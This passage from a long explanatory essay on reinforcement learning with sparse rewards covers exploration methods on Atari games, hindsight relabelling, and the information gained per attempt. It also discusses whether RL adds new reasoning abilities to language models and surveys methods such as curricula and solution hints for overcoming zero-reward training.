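Garcia and colleagues' restarts needed a way to get walkers to promising positions. Mhammedi and Cohan used the score and the novelty measure for this, and exploration failed when they removed the novelty measure. That measure was the same prediction error that Burda and colleagues had used as a reward, but Mhammedi and Cohan used it only to decide where the next random actions should start.

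The search found routes worth an average of 98,249 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* in 400 million frames, or about 11 hours of computing. Policies trained backwards along those routes averaged 196,312. On *Pitfall*, the search took 600 million frames and the policies averaged 101,972. Training the policies to collect the rewards reliably took a further 15 to 20 billion frames, far more than finding the rewards had taken.

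| Method | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall* | Resets to saved states | Game-specific help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0 | −229 | no | none |
| DQN | 0 | −338 | no | none |
| Wayfarer | 4,187 | −3 | no | none |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 | no | – |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | −3 | no | none |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | 6,954 | yes | none |
| Go-Explore, returning by policy | 97,728 | 20,093 | no | room, position, keys |
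| Go-Explore | 1,731,645 | 102,571 | yes | room, position, keys |
| Mhammedi and Cohan | 196,312 | 101,972 | yes | signs of failure |

The method in the last row uses some game knowledge, although Mhammedi and Cohan call it free of domain-specific knowledge. During the search, they counted any lost life as a failure and, in *Pitfall*, any lost points as well. They also blocked a bug in *Montezuma's Revenge* and switched off *Pitfall*'s twenty-minute clock, though the final policies played with the clock running. These are much weaker hints than a map position. The method almost matches the version of Go-Explore given full knowledge of rooms and positions on *Pitfall*, but is far behind it on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

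Acting sensibly doesn't guarantee success in these games either. In *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026), a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 wrote and revised programs that play Atari games. The agent reached the maximum score in *Breakout*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, one unattended run reached 400 points with a program that carried out 86 pre-planned moves, almost regardless of what was happening on the screen. Weng concluded that such games need programs that can save and recover their place in a search, as Go-Explore does.

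### Treating a failure as success at another goal

An agent that misses its goal still reaches some other state, and *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), by Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, uses that state to get a training signal from the failed episode. The agent receives its goal as an input alongside its observations, so one policy can pursue many goals. After each episode, the algorithm stores the experience twice, once with the original goal and once with the goal replaced by a state the agent actually reached.

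Their simplest test was a row of n bits, each 0 or 1. At each step the agent flips one bit, and it has to turn a random starting row into a random target row. The reward is

r = 0 if the row matches the goal, and −1 otherwise.

Suppose the row is 0000, the goal is 1011, and the agent flips bits 1, 2, 2 and 4. It ends with 1001, and every reward has been −1. If we change the goal to 1001, the last flip earns 0, and the agent can learn to flip bit 4 when the row and the goal differ only in that bit. With enough such examples, it learns the general rule of flipping whichever bits differ, which works for the original goals too.

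DQN alone solved the task for up to 13 bits, and with relabelling it solved the task for 50. If an episode allows as many flips as there are bits, random flipping hits a 13-bit target about once in 600 episodes at best, which is often enough to learn from. For 50 bits, it would need more than 20 trillion episodes on average. With relabelling, the agent doesn't have to wait for a success, because every episode reaches some goal it can learn from.

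This works so well because the goals reached by accident resemble the goals that matter. Random flips produce all kinds of rows, and the agent can learn each bit separately. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, however, an untrained agent mostly falls off the first few platforms. Relabelling could teach it to return to any spot it had already visited, which is the skill that Go-Explore's return policy needs, but it would not send the agent anywhere new. Relabelling also requires a way to state the goal, and an agent that has never seen the key cannot set reaching it as a goal.

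### Where novelty misleads

In a 2018 study of curiosity, Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent a button that changed the channel at random. The agent's bonus was its error in predicting what it would see next. It could never predict the next channel, so the bonus never ran out, and the television slowed its progress through the maze considerably.

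Random network distillation suffers less from this problem because it predicts a fixed function of the current screen, not a random event. But if random events keep producing unfamiliar screens, the error still stays high, as Mhammedi and Cohan acknowledge. Danger can have a similar effect. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected the rewards it could reach in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it tended to stay close to the moving skulls. Close escapes are rare in an agent's experience, so they remain novel.

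One remedy is to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for making errors. Static never becomes more predictable, so the agent soon stops getting a bonus for watching it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tested such a bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it produced a meaningful score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation. Another remedy is to ignore whatever the agent cannot influence. In the road-crossing game *Freeway*, the slowest-changing feature Wayfarer found at first was the position of the two slowest cars. Lintunen and Machado therefore also trained it to infer from two screens which action it had taken between them. The feature then tracked the agent's own position on the road.

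Even a well-behaved bonus may not help. *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2020) added several bonuses to the same learning algorithm and tested it on the whole set of Atari games. The bonuses raised the score on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Elsewhere they gave no meaningful gain over ε-greedy exploration, and on games where points are easy to find, the bonuses that did best on *Montezuma's Revenge* often did worse than ε-greedy. Training for five times as long did not change the findings on the hard games. Much of the apparent progress in exploration had come from one game. This doesn't contradict Wayfarer's result, in which options raised its median score about 2.5-fold at 100 million frames, because that result came from ten games that researchers had selected for their difficulty.

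*Montezuma's Revenge* is also unusually well suited to systematic search. Uber's first version of Go-Explore with game knowledge divided the screen into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, giving about 3,000 positions across a level's 24 rooms, before counting keys. An agent can visit all of them, even though the action sequences that lead there are too numerous to count. How the program groups states matters as much as how it searches them. In *TopoExplore* (2026), a more elaborate rule for choosing where to return raised Go-Explore's score, but the gain seems to have come from added cues about keys and doors.

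An agent on the monkeys' machine has nothing to group, because every new sequence of presses is equally unfamiliar. Seeking novelty would keep it from repeating itself but gain it almost nothing else. Text has the same structure, which makes it difficult to give a language model an exploration bonus. Nearly all long strings of letters are gibberish that nobody has typed before.

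## How prior knowledge raises the chance of a first success

The first part of the reply to the objection is that a capable agent doesn't start out acting at random. A pretrained language model, for example, almost never writes gibberish, so it doesn't have to search through it. But an agent can be far better than random and still have no realistic chance of earning a reward.

### Competence at each step works like a threshold

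In the sixty-step task with four actions, a random agent picks the right action a quarter of the time. If a better agent picks it with probability q at every step, independently of its other choices, its chance of success is q⁶⁰.

| Chance of the right action at each step | Chance of success per attempt | Average wait at one attempt per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.5 × 10⁻³⁷ | 4 × 10²⁸ years |
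| 0.5 | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 37 billion years |
| 0.75 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 year |
| 0.8 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 days |
| 0.9 | 1 in 560 | 9 minutes |
| 0.95 | 1 in 22 | 22 seconds |
| 0.99 | 55% | 2 seconds |

Raising the chance of a correct action at each step from 0.25 to 0.5 multiplies the success probability by more than a billion billion, yet the agent would still wait longer than the age of the universe for its first success. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies the success probability by only about 1,200 but cuts the wait from eight days to nine minutes. The per-step chance therefore works like a threshold. An agent below it can be much better than a random one and still, in practice, never succeed, while an agent above it can start learning almost at once.

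More computing power lowers the threshold only slightly. An agent that makes n attempts needs q to be about n^(−1/60) to expect one success. The threshold is 89% for a thousand attempts, 79% for a million and 71% for a billion. Longer tasks raise it. With 600 steps and a thousand attempts, the agent would need to be right at 98.9% of steps.

An agent above the threshold also improves quickly. If its first successes raise q from 90% to 91%, its chance of success rises from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 290, which gives it about twice as many successes to learn from.

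Agents with the same average accuracy can have very different chances of success. Suppose an agent picks the right action 99.9% of the time at 54 of the 60 steps, but only 1% of the time at the other six. It is still right 90% of the time on average, but it succeeds about once in a trillion attempts, compared with once in 560 for an agent that is right 90% of the time at every step. Like the macaques that kept pressing S, it has a habit that makes the reward harder to find, and its skill at the other steps can't make up for that. The formula also applies only if one wrong action ruins the attempt, so an agent that can notice and correct its mistakes could succeed with a lower q.

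### What pretraining changes

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4 uses about 100,000 tokens, according to Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). An untrained model with that vocabulary has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing the one correct next token. It needs about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of at least one success, while a pretrained model that gives the correct token a probability of one half needs five.

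The gap widens with every extra token. The untrained model would take 10 billion attempts on average to produce an answer of two particular tokens. The pretrained model would take four on average if it also gave the second token a probability of one half.

Pretraining can begin with an untrained model because it doesn't depend on lucky guesses. After each prediction, the training program makes the token that actually came next more likely. The model therefore learns from its first example, even if it would never have produced the right token itself.

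A language model trains on so much text that it learns general patterns, such as how a proof usually proceeds, and can apply them to problems outside that text, whereas Dawkins's weasel program could only reproduce its one target line.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how much reinforcement learning can achieve from such a start. Its developers gave a pretrained model questions with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics, programming and logic (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The model wrote 16 solutions to each question. Each solution could earn one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format, but none for individual steps of reasoning. The learning algorithm compared each solution's reward with the average for all 16, much like the rule in the two-button example.

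On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, the model's pass rate rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem, accuracy reached 86.7%.

At a pass rate of 15.6%, a group of 16 solutions contains 2.5 correct ones on average. If all problems were equally hard, only about 7% of groups would contain no correct solutions. The model therefore had successes to learn from at the start, at least on the easier problems.

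The "zero" in the model's name means that its developers skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples, but the model still started with prior knowledge. It made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps, with 512 solutions per step. An untrained model would probably not have found a particular two-token answer in that many attempts. AlphaZero did start from random play, but self-play gave it wins from the beginning.

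### How much a pass-or-fail reward can teach

The threshold also appears in a calculation of how much an agent can learn from each attempt. In information theory, an event with probability p provides −log₂ p bits of information when it happens, so a fair coin toss provides one bit and a rarer event provides more. An attempt with success probability p provides −log₂ p bits if it succeeds and −log₂(1 − p) bits if it fails. Weighting these by how often they happen gives the average:

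H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Success probability | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15.6% | 2.7 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 1 in 560 | 9.1 | 0.0026 | 0.019 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.000014 | 0.00018 |

A rare success is very informative, but the agent spends nearly all its time on failures that reveal almost nothing. In pretraining, an untrained model gains 16.6 bits each time it sees the correct token, about 92,000 times as much as it would gain on average from feedback on whether its guess was right. Seeing the answer is always at least as informative as that feedback, because the answer can be used to check the guess.

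The length of an attempt also matters, because the model gets only one verdict per attempt, however much it writes. Ord estimates that a model in the later stages of pretraining can gain about 3 bits per token. Reasoning models at the time of OpenAI's o1 often wrote more than 10,000 tokens per problem, so they gained less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or two, he suggests that an attempt takes about a million tokens, which means less than a millionth of a bit per token. By these figures, pretraining provides between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token as reinforcement learning.

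Even these estimates assume the best case, in which the model succeeds half the time. A late reward increases the computation needed for each bit of information, and if the reward is also rare, each attempt yields hardly any information on average.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's pass rate on AIME problems rose fivefold in training, though the amount of feedback alone would suggest that it learned very little. Its 5.3 million right-or-wrong verdicts contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. By Ord's figures, GPT-4's pretraining offered over five million times as much information.

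The likely explanation is that the bits from rewards are all about the task. Most of what a model can learn from ordinary text is about other things, such as which of two synonyms a writer happened to choose. A reward shows only whether the attempt worked, which is what the developers want to improve. Ord accepts much of this. He notes that the exact wording of a hasty online comment is worth little, and that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, so the difference may matter less than it appears.

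But a few bits of well-targeted information from rewards are enough only if the model needs a small change. They would not be enough for it to learn a language from scratch, because that requires a lot of information and the model's attempts would almost never succeed. Developers often add a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, called mid-training, in which the model trains on text that resembles the tasks to come. Mid-training raises the model's pass rate before it receives its first reward and leaves it less to learn from rewards.

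*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how small the change can be. It compared a pretrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a copy that reinforcement learning had improved from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. The original model then wrote the solutions, but the trained model chose the token wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens, yet it raised the pass rate to 18.4%, achieving about nine-tenths of the full improvement.

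The trained model nearly always opened with the word "Alright". When the original model had to start with that word but wrote everything else itself, its pass rate rose to 13.2%, a gain about a third as large as the one from training. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 17 bits of information.

Still, the mixed solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% amounted to some 250 tokens from the trained model, and each one affected everything the original model wrote afterwards. These solutions were also nearly twice as long as the original model's own. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the original model's preferred token at the same kind of position, the pass rate reached only 14.7%, so the trained model's particular choices mattered.

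### New abilities or more reliable ones

If reinforcement learning changes so little, it may only make a model more reliable at what it could already do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary pass rate. Training that only improved reliability would raise pass@1 but not pass@k for large k.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared pretrained models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. In mathematics, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and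 image problems showed similar patterns.

On a competition set, the original model could already solve almost all the problems that the trained model could solve. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods do not produce fundamentally new reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did increase the range of problems the model could solve.

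Lucky guesses could distort such a comparison. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked one at random would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to AIME problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. With one ambiguous case excluded, the original model had at least one properly reasoned solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

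Even if these measurements are right, making steps more reliable can amount to a new ability. Suppose a task requires twenty correct steps and the original model gets each right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts, so a thousand attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time and becomes usable for the task, even though the original model could already perform every step.

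Whether an ability counts as new depends on how many attempts the test allows. With unlimited attempts, no ability would be new, because random tokens would eventually produce every solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that their original models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is few enough to run in practice.

Reinforcement learning could not start directly on the twenty-step task, because nearly every attempt would fail. The model would first have to practise the steps on shorter tasks, such as one with five steps, where it would succeed once in 32 attempts. If the original model can't perform one of the twenty steps at all, becoming more reliable at the other nineteen won't enable it to complete the task.

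Most of the newer evidence is consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published models with the starting models they were trained from, which already reasoned at length before answering. Some of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit. Where the starting model usually finished in time, the trained model was right more often.

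Yang also looked for problems on which the starting model completed eight attempts, all wrong, but which the trained model could solve. After subtracting the reverse cases, such problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score on any of four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, about five still qualified after Yang reran the models or read their solutions. But many of the starting models had already learned from stronger models, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

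The same data bear on Ord's suspicion that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks they practise but does little for anything else. DeepMind's early Atari agents, for instance, usually learned a second game less well after training on a first. Yang's models had practised almost entirely on mathematics, but their physics answers also became more reliable in all 16 cases where the starting model usually finished in time. The average gain was about three percentage points. Physics uses a lot of mathematics, however, so this shows improvement only in a closely related subject.

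*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a test on 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. Given up to 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29. The problems were not very hard for it, since 23.5% of its single attempts were correct. The study also found that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

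Training can also remove abilities. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines problems that the original model rarely solves and the trained model no longer solves. One likely reason is that successes on these problems seldom appear in training. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts contains no success 85% of the time. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the model and may make the rare solution even rarer.

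The loss may come partly from reduced variety. With 256 attempts per problem, Zhang and colleagues' mixture of two models solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. The mixture achieved nearly all of the trained model's gains on single attempts while keeping more of the original model's variety. Yue and colleagues tried to restore variety by making the trained models' choices more random. This helped slightly but did not close the gap.

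The clearest result on the other side comes from combining reinforcement learning with help from a teacher. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used 256 attempts per problem to find where each of five models began to fail. A teacher supplied worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and each model trained on these before ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the original models, while reinforcement learning without a teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. The new ideas seem to have come from the teacher, so the result fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation.

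*Pixel is All You Need* (2026) provides different evidence, from very small models that reason in a series of image frames. Models that learned from their own attempts through reinforcement learning mostly matched or beat models trained on the best possible examples. On word problems, the larger model scored 84.6% with reinforcement learning and 39.0% with examples. On another task, the larger model used about four frames per problem after reinforcement learning, compared with 3.3 or 3.4 after training on examples, so it made fewer errors in each frame. Reinforcement learning had changed how the model worked, but the comparison does not show whether the original model would sometimes have worked the same way.

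In these experiments, reinforcement learning on its own seems mainly to turn occasional successes into regular ones. None of the experiments used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, so they don't show what much longer training does for the largest models. In Yang's own training run on physics, a problem's pass rate rose only after the model had solved that problem at least once, so a model that never solves a problem needs some help besides reinforcement learning.

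### Random and capable agents on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, allows a direct comparison between random play and capable agents. The games come without instructions or a stated goal (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press a few keys, click on a cell, or both. Each game has at least six levels.

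A level that required clicks on ten particular cells in order would have 4,096¹⁰ possible sequences, which equals 4⁶⁰, the number in the sixty-step task. Real levels are easier because an object usually covers several cells.

The designers tested the games with random play and required that it not beat any level after the first within a million steps. They allowed random players to pass the first level occasionally because it serves as a tutorial. Random play therefore fails on the later levels partly because the designers made that a requirement. ARC Prize described some games in an earlier preview as "too friendly to random search".

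People can solve all the games, but the best AI models scored 0.26% when ARC Prize released the set in March 2026. A player gets little credit for solving a level if it needs many more actions than people do. The models had plenty of prior knowledge and did not act at random, but that was not enough for a high score.

Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its highest effort setting, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. These results came from a setup that preserved the model's earlier reasoning between moves. In the standard setup, where it could keep only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7%. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with its reasoning preserved, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

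ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even on games it could solve. That is still true of brute-force methods, but the best models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's rules. GPT-6 Astra wrote compact notes on where objects were, how they affected each other and what it planned to do next. It could learn something from every change on the screen, long before it completed a level.

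### Why a founder does not need millions of failed companies

People also learn from much more than final outcomes. If one new company in a thousand became very large, finding out whether a given company did so would provide only about 0.011 bits of information on average, after years of work. Nobody could learn to build a business from that alone, yet Jeff Bezos succeeded with Amazon, the first company he founded.

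One famous success is weak evidence by itself that founders choose better than at random, because many people start companies and the public mostly hears about the winners. Some of the search is spread across many founders, as it is across the billion monkeys. But people have started far fewer than 10¹⁸ companies, so founders must be choosing much better than at random.

Founders' prior knowledge is part of the explanation. A new founder can already read a contract, can guess what will annoy a customer, and has heard how other companies failed. Once the company exists, the founder also gets feedback every day, such as when a customer refuses to pay or a new employee turns out to be good at the job. The founder can learn how the business works from these events, even if the company eventually fails.

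A founder also rejects most ideas before trying them. Founders have an enormous number of thoughts over the years, and only some seem promising. This quick judgment works like a reward, since it affects which ideas they pursue and what they think of next. It takes seconds, whereas testing the same idea in a real company could take months. Like the value function of Sutton's founder, it helps only if it is roughly right from the start.

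An agent rewarded only for its company's value after ten years would receive no reward for individual decisions along the way. It would need to have learned how to judge those decisions in earlier training, or its developers would have to reward it for something sooner.

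## What happens when a capable model never succeeds

A language model that solves most school algebra problems can still fail an olympiad problem every time it tries. It writes sensible mathematics instead of random letters, but if every attempt fails, the training signal is exactly zero, and the model learns no more from that problem than the monkeys learn from their buttons. This state is called the zero-reward barrier. Unlike the monkeys, the model can earn rewards on other problems. Those rewards may change how it approaches this one, and most ways around the barrier depend on that.

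### How training on groups of attempts stalls

Developers often train language models with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the method that compared each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's solutions with the average for its group. *LatentRevise* (2026) gives a common formula for the credit, or advantage, of solution i:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / (s + ε).

Here Rᵢ is the solution's reward, R̄ is the group's average reward, s is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

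If one solution out of eight is correct and earns 1, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct solution gets an advantage of about +2.6, and each wrong one gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, as in the two-button example, and the problem has no effect on the model.

The table shows how likely a group is to contain at least one success.

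| Success probability | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | almost certain |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% | almost certain |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 9.7% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0008% | 0.006% | 0.1% |

If each attempt has a 0.001 probability of success, the chance of at least one success in a group of eight is 1 − 0.999⁸, or 0.8%, so the model learns nothing from about 124 of every 125 groups. Larger groups make a success on any given problem more likely, but each success still takes about a thousand attempts on average.

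Many ordinary training problems are this hard for small models. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a four-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each problem in a widely used mathematics set, and it failed every attempt on more than half of the problems. They note that common training programs discard such problems, which are the hardest ones, to save computing time.

A model may be able to solve a problem it has never solved. If it has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, it will fail 64 times in a row more than half the time. Other problems go unsolved because they have no answer. In *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) collected 8,922 problems that a model had failed 64 times each. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, judged about a third of them to be incomplete or unanswerable.

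### The star-graph experiment

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a task on which their model really was stuck. The task uses a star graph, which has a centre and several branches, each a chain of numbered points. The model receives a list of the connections and must write out the path from the centre to the end of one particular branch. It earns a reward only if the whole path is correct.

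The hard version had ten branches of length ten. A model that could follow a branch without mistakes, but chose one at random, would succeed one time in ten. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct earned no reward in training, which suggests that it couldn't reliably follow a branch.

They first tried a version of GRPO, which failed as expected. They then tried three methods designed to get more out of sparse rewards:

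- **Better credit assignment.** VinePPO scores each step of a solution separately. The model writes several continuations from just before the step and several from just after it, and the step's score is the change in the share that succeed. Here every continuation failed, so every step scored zero.
- **Denser rewards.** Rewarding Progress works in a similar way, but a second model, called the prover, writes the continuations. The first prover they used also failed every time.
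- **More diversity.** Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one of several attempts right, which should encourage it to vary them. When failure is very likely, however, the method puts very large weights on failed attempts. The model's output collapsed into repeated characters. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model prevented the collapse, but the success rate stayed at zero.

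Prakash and Buvanesh also gave Rewarding Progress two better provers, which solved the hard task about 65% and 85% of the time. Steps then received non-zero scores 50–60% of the time, but the model didn't learn the task, and its answers often degenerated into repetition. The researchers suspect the provers were too different from the model. A step that is useful to a prover able to follow branches may not help a model without that ability.

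All four methods worked on a small graph with three branches of length three, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time. They could make occasional successes more frequent but could not produce a first success.

Prakash and Buvanesh then went back to GRPO and changed only the training problems, mixing easier graphs with the hard ones in equal proportions.

| Easier graphs added | Learned the hard task? | What the model did |
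|---|---|---|
| 5 branches of length 5 | yes | solved the hard graphs too |
| 2 branches of length 5 | no | often explored two branches, then answered |
| 5 branches of length 2 | no | looked up the answer directly in the list of connections |
| all three kinds | yes | solved every kind of graph |

In the two mixtures that failed, the average reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easier half and none of the hard half. Shortcuts earned reward on the easier graphs, but they don't work on graphs with ten long branches. A graph with five branches of length five is small enough for the model to solve occasionally but too big for the shortcuts to work.

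The prover with 65% accuracy helps explain why this worked. It had trained only on graphs with five branches of length five, so practice on those alone got it most of the way to solving the hard ones. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the model learns skills, such as following a branch to its end and then going back to try another. It can then search among a few useful routines instead of all possible sequences of tokens.

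It is often hard to know in advance which easier problems will teach the right skill, so one recommendation is to include problems of every available difficulty. The evidence for this comes from one artificial task and one small model. The approach also works only if the model can already solve some of the problems occasionally.

Robots can benefit from the same approach. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a model that at first succeeded in about 2% of episodes on three sets of tasks and 0.4% on a set of longer tasks, and that almost never succeeded on most tasks in another collection. Training began with the three easiest sets and added the longer tasks next. It then moved on to the two tasks from the last collection on which the model was by then succeeding most often.

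### When easy problems get in the way

Qu and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics. They selected problems that their model had failed to solve in 128 attempts, then trained it on 256 of these problems, with or without easier ones. The table shows how often a single attempt at the hard problems succeeded after training. The last column is for their own method, which adds hints.

| Training problems | Without hints | With hints |
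|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.6% | – |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 15.5% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 14.3% |
| 256 hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 14.0% |

One proposed explanation for the harm is ray interference, in which training keeps improving the model on problems where it already earns rewards, and this slows its progress on other problems. In a test that paired one hard problem with one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem delayed learning on the hard problem much more than a closely related easy problem did.

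Two differences between the tasks help reconcile the studies. Star graphs with five branches require the same routine as those with ten, whereas two olympiad problems may have little in common. The model also occasionally solved the hard mathematics problems. At a success rate of 0.6%, about 4% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success, or roughly 11 of the 256 problems on the first pass. Training on the hard problems alone could therefore build on these successes, and adding easy problems could disrupt that progress. Training on the hard star graphs alone made no progress that easy graphs could disrupt.

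Easy problems still improved results on other tests. Adding 1,000 of them without hints raised the model's score on the 2025 AIME competition from 49.6% to 61.9%. A developer looking only at that score would not notice that the model had almost stopped learning from the hardest problems.

### Using a known solution

The hints come from solutions that people have already written. Qu and colleagues call their method Privileged On-Policy Exploration, or POPE:

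1. Find the shortest opening section of a written solution that lets the model finish the problem at least once.
2. Give the model the problem and that opening, and tell it to continue from there.
3. Train it with ordinary rewards on an equal mixture of problems with and without the openings.

As in the sixty-step task, where the agent began near the end, the model starts from a point from which it can succeed. But POPE keeps that starting point the same throughout training, so the model must still learn to work out the opening on its own. Qu and colleagues think it can because it often goes back over the opening while it works, which gives it practice on positions closer to the start. When they told the model not to repeat or rephrase any of the opening, it did better on problems with hints but worse on the same problems without them.

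After being trained to copy human-written solutions, the model solved the hard problems in only 2.0% of attempts, compared with 13.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Human-written solutions often leave out steps and follow a different style of reasoning from the model's.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, avoided this by having the model rewrite the solutions. They showed it the first 80% of a written solution and asked it to solve the problem from the beginning in its own way. They then trained the model on its correct answers before starting reinforcement learning.

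Cog-DRIFT needs only the final answer. It presents each problem first with four possible answers, then with ten, then with part of the answer filled in, and finally in its original form. If the answer is 101, for example, the third version shows the first digit and two blanks. The model moves on to the next version of a problem once at least half its attempts are correct.

Multiple choice makes rewards more common partly because the model can guess correctly. The model chose the right answer out of four 33.8% of the time, while random guessing would get 25%. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, about two-thirds of its correct answers were guesses. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its correct solutions in one format at a time. The model then solved 11.1% of the original problems after practice with four choices, 15.5% with ten and 18.9% with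 partly filled-in answers. The harder formats may have worked better because fewer of their correct answers were lucky guesses.

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) uses a written solution to create intermediate rewards, which give credit for progress on each segment. In the paper's analysis, the method's advantage over a single final reward grows exponentially with the length of the task, much as in the milestone formula.

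| Method | Outside help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | opening of a correct solution | 15.5% success on hard problems, compared with 13.6% for ordinary training |
| Cog-DRIFT | correct answer, and a stronger model to remove faulty problems | 10.1% and 8.6% success for two models, compared with 6.4% and 0% for ordinary training |
| Reference-guided fine-tuning | most of a correct solution | with hints, solved 5.85% of problems that 64 ordinary attempts had not |
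| Progressive point matching | one complete correct solution | improvement on very hard problems where a final reward alone produced none |

The studies used different problems, so we can't rank the methods by these percentages. Some of the gains are also smaller than they look. With hints, Wu and colleagues' model solved 5.85% of the problems for the first time but failed 3.61% that it had solved without hints, a net gain of 2.2 percentage points. Chance differences between two sets of 64 attempts probably explain some of the new solutions.

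Reference-guided fine-tuning raised scores after reinforcement learning by 0.5 to 2.9 points on three competition tests. Increasing the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 64, without fine-tuning, raised them by 3.7 to 6.2 points. More attempts are therefore a strong alternative when the model's success rate is low but not negligible.

None of these four methods can be used directly on an unsolved problem, because nobody has a solution to take hints from. Cog-DRIFT requires only an answer, but Chen and colleagues trained their model on problems that a stronger model could already solve. Of the original 8,922 problems, they kept only the 958 on which GPT-5.4's most common answer matched the answer key.

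### Learning without a known solution

Another model can sometimes provide the missing feedback. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge estimates the probability r that an answer is correct and gives its reasoning a progress score g. The reward is

r + (1 − r) × 0.5 × g.

Eight wrong answers can then receive eight different rewards, so the training signal is no longer zero. But the judge must recognise progress on a problem the model can't solve. The judge's rewards worked as well as checking against an answer key when the researchers trained on the full set of problems, but less well when they trained only on hard ones.

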